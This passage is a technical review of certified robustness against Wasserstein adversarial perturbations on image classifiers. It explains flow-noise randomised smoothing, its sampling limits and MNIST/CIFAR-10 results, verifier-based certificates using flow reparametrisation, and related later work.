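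$$\sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij}\,\|p_j - p_i\|^2 \;-\; \Big\|\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(p_j - p_i)\Big\|^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$. When a plan moves the whole image one pixel to the right, both terms equal 1 and the variation is zero. When it moves half of the mass one pixel left and the other half one pixel right, the movements cancel in the second term and the variation is 1.

The variation depends on the transport plan as well as the resulting image. In the six-pixel row from earlier, moving the first white pixel three places produces the same image as shifting the whole block by one, at the same transport cost, but has a variation of 2 instead of 0. A larger obstacle is that the limit isn't convex, because the formula subtracts a squared term. Existing projection methods therefore can't easily include it. Hu's group also proposes a simpler approach, blurring the gradient before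 each step so that neighbouring pixels change in similar ways, but tests neither idea.

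## Proving robustness to Wasserstein perturbations

Surviving known attacks doesn't prove that a network is robust. The MNIST network that Wong and colleagues adversarially trained withstood the 2019 attack but not the stronger ones that followed. An attack can fail because the Wasserstein ball contains no adversarial example or because the search missed one, and the measured accuracy is the same in both cases. Levine and Feizi wanted to escape the cycle of new attacks defeating new defences. In 2019 they produced the first certified radius for this threat model, meaning a budget within which no attack can change the label.

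### Why ranges for single pixels fail

Many proofs for L-infinity limits start with a range for each pixel. If a pixel's value is 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, its range is 0.4 to 0.6. The prover then works out the range of values that each unit in the network can take, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed image changes the label. The starting ranges describe an L-infinity ball exactly, because its limit applies to each pixel separately.

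A Wasserstein budget limits the total movement of mass across the image. On an average MNIST digit, a budget of 0.01 is enough to move one white pixel's mass by one step. This can turn a black pixel beside a stroke white or, if the proof ignores the upper limit on brightness, empty any one white pixel into its neighbour. Each of these pixels therefore has a range of 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can bring a full unit of mass from ten steps away, so most of the background has the full range too.

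Each range is correct for its own pixel, but together they allow every pixel to change at once, which would take far more than the budget. For any digit of at least average mass, the ranges at a budget of 0.01 include a black image, because the budget is enough to empty any single pixel. If the classifier labels the black image "1", for example, a proof that relies only on these ranges can succeed only for 1s, however robust the classifier is and however precisely the prover handles the later layers.

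### Adding noise to flows

Levine and Feizi use randomised smoothing instead of ranges. Other researchers had already used this method to prove robustness under norm limits. It turns an ordinary network, the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier, which labels an image by majority vote over the base classifier's labels for many noisy copies. Most noisy copies of a slightly changed image could also have come from the original, so the vote can't change much.

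Wasserstein smoothing adds noise to the flows between adjacent pixels. For an MNIST digit, the method draws 1,512 random numbers, one for each pair of adjacent pixels, and moves that much mass between them. The numbers come from a Laplace distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, whose density is proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{2}|t|/\sigma}$. The noise keeps the total mass at 1 but can make pixels negative. This doesn't affect the proof, because the base classifier accepts any numbers as pixel values. Levine and Feizi train the base classifier on images with the same noise.

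Flows add together, so an attacker who applies a flow $\delta$ only shifts the centre of the noise from zero to $\delta$. If the original and attacked images are a city-block Wasserstein distance of $\rho$ apart, some flow of total size $\rho$ turns one into the other, so the shift has an L1 length of $\rho$.

Moving the centre of Laplace noise that far changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma}$. The attacker can therefore reduce the winning class's share of the vote by at most this factor, and increase any other class's share by at most the same factor. The winner can't lose if

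$$p_A \ge e^{2\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma}\, p_B,$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the winner and the runner-up on the original image. This is an existing certificate for L1 changes, from a 2019 result by Lécuyer and colleagues, applied to flows instead of pixels.

To cover the Euclidean distances that Wong and colleagues use, Levine and Feizi replace $\rho$ with $\sqrt{2}\rho$, which changes the exponent to $4\rho/\sigma$. They also replace the runner-up's share with $1-p$, where $p$ is the winner's share, so that they have to estimate only one number. The condition becomes

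$$p \ge e^{4\rho/\sigma}(1-p), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \rho \le \frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

### From votes to a radius

If the noise is 0.01 and 99.9% of noisy copies get the same label, then $p/(1-p)$ is 999, its logarithm is 6.9, and the certified radius is 0.0025 × 6.9, or about 0.017. On an average digit, this radius covers any perturbation that moves the mass of 1.7 white pixels by one step.

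Measuring the exact share would take infinitely many noisy copies. Levine and Feizi instead use 1,000 copies to guess the winner, then another 10,000 to find a lower bound on its share with 95% confidence. Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the share is 100%. A class with a share of 0.9997 would still win all 10,000 votes about 5% of the time, since $0.9997^{10{,}000} \approx 0.05$. The test therefore can't establish a share above 0.9997, which gives a radius of about 0.020 with noise of 0.01. The radius grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so doubling this maximum would take about 33 million unanimous votes.

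The certificate applies to the majority vote, not the base classifier, so labelling a single image also takes many runs of the network (10,000 in these experiments). The smoothed classifier abstains if the vote is too close.

Adding more noise raises the radius for a given share of the vote, but it also makes the base classifier less accurate, which lowers the share. The table shows this trade-off on MNIST and includes a simpler method that adds Laplace noise directly to the pixels. The median radius is the largest at which at least half of the test digits are correctly classified and certified. Accuracies are in percent.

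| Noise | Flow noise: accuracy | Base classifier | Median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy | Base classifier | Median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 98.71 | 97.94 | 0.0101 | 98.87 | 97.47 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 97.98 | 94.95 | 0.0132 | 97.44 | 89.32 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 93.99 | 79.72 | 0.0095 | 91.11 | 67.08 | 0.0030 |
| 0.05 | 74.22 | 43.67 | 0 | 61.44 | 33.80 | 0 |

The best median radius, 0.0132, covers moving about 1.3 white pixels of an average digit by one step. At the lowest noise level, the median is 0.0101, the maximum that 10,000 samples can certify. At least half of the digits must therefore have had unanimous votes, so more samples would have increased the median without any change to the network.

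On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi added independent noise to the flows in each colour channel. The best median radius was 0.000223, with a noise level of 0.0002 and 77.57% accuracy. On an average image, this radius covers moving only a third of a unit of mass by one step. Reducing the noise to 0.00005 raised accuracy to 87.01% but lowered the median radius to 0.000101, again the maximum that the sampling allows.

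### Why flow noise does less harm

The pixel-noise method relies on the L1 distance between two images being at most twice their Wasserstein distance. Its condition has the exponent $4\sqrt{2}\rho/\sigma$, so for the same share of the vote, flow noise certifies a radius 1.41 times as large. The measured advantage is larger, at 2.5 times with a noise level of 0.01 and 2.1 times when each method uses its best noise level.

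The rest of the advantage comes from the base classifier, which is more accurate with flow noise than with pixel noise at the same level. Levine and Feizi explain this with a square patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels whose total brightness helps to identify the digit, for instance by showing whether a stroke passes through it. Pixel noise adds $k^2$ independent errors to that total, giving a variance of $k^2\sigma^2$, proportional to the patch's area. Flow noise changes the total only when mass crosses one of the $4k$ pixel borders around the patch's edge, so the variance is $4k\sigma^2$, proportional to the perimeter.

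For a 10 by 10 patch, the standard deviation of the total is $10\sigma$ with pixel noise and $6.3\sigma$ with flow noise. For patches less than four pixels wide, flow noise gives the larger standard deviation. A single pixel has four borders, so its standard deviation is $2\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. At the best noise level for MNIST, this single-pixel deviation is about twice the value of a white pixel in an average digit, yet the base classifier labels 94.95% of noisy digits correctly. It presumably relies on regions more than on individual pixels, although Levine and Feizi offer the patch argument only as a plausible intuition.

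### The gap between certified and empirical radius

Levine and Feizi also ran the 2019 attack on their smoothed MNIST classifier. The attack needed a median budget about 100 times the median certified radius. Some of this gap could be robustness that the proof doesn't capture, and some could be due to the weakness of the attack.

A majority vote has no useful gradient, so they attacked the average of the base classifier's softmax scores over 128 noisy copies of each image. At every iteration, they checked the actual vote with 10,000 copies. They counted an abstention as a success for the attacker and stopped at the first wrong vote, so they call the measured accuracy a lower bound on the true accuracy under attack. This bound applies only to that particular attack, and a stronger one could reduce accuracy much further.

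The stronger attacks from 2020 fool a standard MNIST network at a budget of about 0.13, only ten times the certified median. On CIFAR-10, dual projection fools a standard network on most images at a budget of 0.001, less than five times the certified median. These networks differ from the smoothed ones, and no one appears to have published a test of Wasserstein smoothing against the 2020 attacks. But the comparison suggests that much of the hundredfold gap may come from the weakness of the attack used to measure it, since a stronger attack would shrink the gap without affecting the certificates.

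The proof is also looser than it needs to be. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) derives a tight radius for Laplace noise under an L1 limit. Converted to flows and Euclidean distance, it is

$$\rho < \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

With noise of 0.01 and a share of 99.9%, this formula gives 0.031 instead of 0.017. Both formulas depend only on the noise and the share, so the published medians can be converted without new training or sampling. The best MNIST median rises from 0.0132 to about 0.023, and the best CIFAR-10 median from 0.000223 to about 0.00038.

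### Giving flows to existing verifiers

Wegel and colleagues prove robustness without noise or voting, using existing verifiers. These programs analyse a network's weights to prove that it gives the same label to every input in a given set. A Wasserstein ball becomes an L1 ball when the input is a flow, and some verifiers accept an L1 ball as the set.

To let the network accept flows, Wegel and colleagues choose a fixed reference image $R$ and describe every other image by a flow that produces it from $R$. The image is then $R + A\delta$, where $A$ is a fixed matrix that adds each flow to one pixel and subtracts it from the neighbour. If the network's first layer computes $Wx + b$, substituting gives

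$$W(R + A\delta) + b = (WA)\,\delta + (WR + b).$$

This is another linear layer with different weights, so the rest of the network stays the same. If the verifier proves that the label is constant within an L1 distance of $\epsilon$ from the image's flow, the label is also constant within a city-block Wasserstein distance of $\epsilon$ from the image.

The new weight for the flow between two neighbouring pixels is the difference between the pixels' original weights, so a budget of $\epsilon$ can change a first-layer unit by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. This works where separate pixel ranges fail because the budget is shared across the whole image, while separate ranges in effect allow the full budget at every pixel.

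A basic proof also has to cover flows that would leave pixels with negative mass, which can reduce the certified radius. Wegel and colleagues exclude these flows with the constraint $R + A\delta \ge 0$, which turns the ball into a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides that some verifiers can also handle. In one example with a linear classifier, this increased the certified radius by a factor of about 1.6. With a complete verifier, which always finds a proof if one exists, the method would give the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, though still without an upper limit on pixel brightness.

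Wegel and colleagues tested FROWN, an incomplete verifier, on a three-layer fully connected network and 100 MNIST images. The certified radius was about four times that of a smoothed classifier whose base classifier had a similar accuracy, around 98%. That accuracy matches the noise level of 0.005 in the table, where the number of samples limited the median radius, so the comparison may understate the radius that smoothing can certify. They also don't say whether they converted between city-block and Euclidean distance, which could account for a factor of 1.4.

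They also tried six reference images, including random noise, single points and MNIST digits. The average radius hardly changed, but the radius for an individual image varied considerably, so they recommend keeping the largest of the six radii. This variation is hard to explain because the reference cancels out mathematically. A flow $\eta$ added to an image $\mu$ always produces $\mu + A\eta$, whichever reference the calculation started from, so a verifier like FROWN should return the same radius each time. The variation may come from numerical error or from a random choice in the test. Taking the largest radius isn't clearly safe until someone identifies the cause.

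Wegel and colleagues don't claim their guarantees are better in general. FROWN scales very badly with a network's depth, while smoothing works for any classifier of any depth because it only counts votes. But on a small network, a verifier gives a guarantee without a confidence level, and the network can label each image in a single run.

### Certificates since 2021

No later work appears to give new certificates for moving pixel mass within an image. The closest is *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, which applies Wasserstein smoothing to heartbeat recordings. With noise of 0.01, certified accuracy was 100% at very small radii, fell as the radius grew, and levelled off beyond 0.1. The plateau can't be a valid guarantee by Levine and Feizi's standard, because the study averaged predictions over only 100 noisy copies, and at 95% confidence even 100 unanimous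 predictions certify a radius of at most about 0.012. As a practical defence, the smoothing recovered little accuracy on attacked recordings once the attack's budget passed 0.06.

Certificates for L1 changes to pixels have improved far more. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a linear approximation of the network to calculate the effect of Laplace noise. It reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3.0, compared with 7.1% for an earlier Laplace method. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the bound between L1 and Wasserstein distance converts that radius to a Wasserstein radius of about 0.001 for an average photograph. This is more than four times the best CIFAR-10 median from 2019, even though the new method doesn't use flows.

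Not every improvement carries over to flows. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) calculates the vote exactly instead of sampling it, which removes both the confidence level and the sampling maximum, but its noise isn't simply added to the input. Many flows produce the same image, and additive noise has the same effect on the image whichever flow the method starts from. With other kinds of noise, two flows that produce the same image could receive different labels, and the 2019 proof would no longer apply.

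Certificates for distributional robustness cover a different threat model, in which the whole data distribution shifts. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) and *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2023) guarantee a model's average accuracy under such shifts, but not its robustness on any individual image.

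*DeformRS* (2021) and *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) certify networks against deformations that displace each pixel's coordinates. A deformation can add brightness by stretching a white area, which a Wasserstein attack can't do, while a Wasserstein attack can split one pixel's mass between several neighbours. Neither kind of certificate therefore implies the other. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* can also require neighbouring pixels to move in similar ways, a constraint similar to the smoothness limit Hu and colleagues proposed for Wasserstein attacks.
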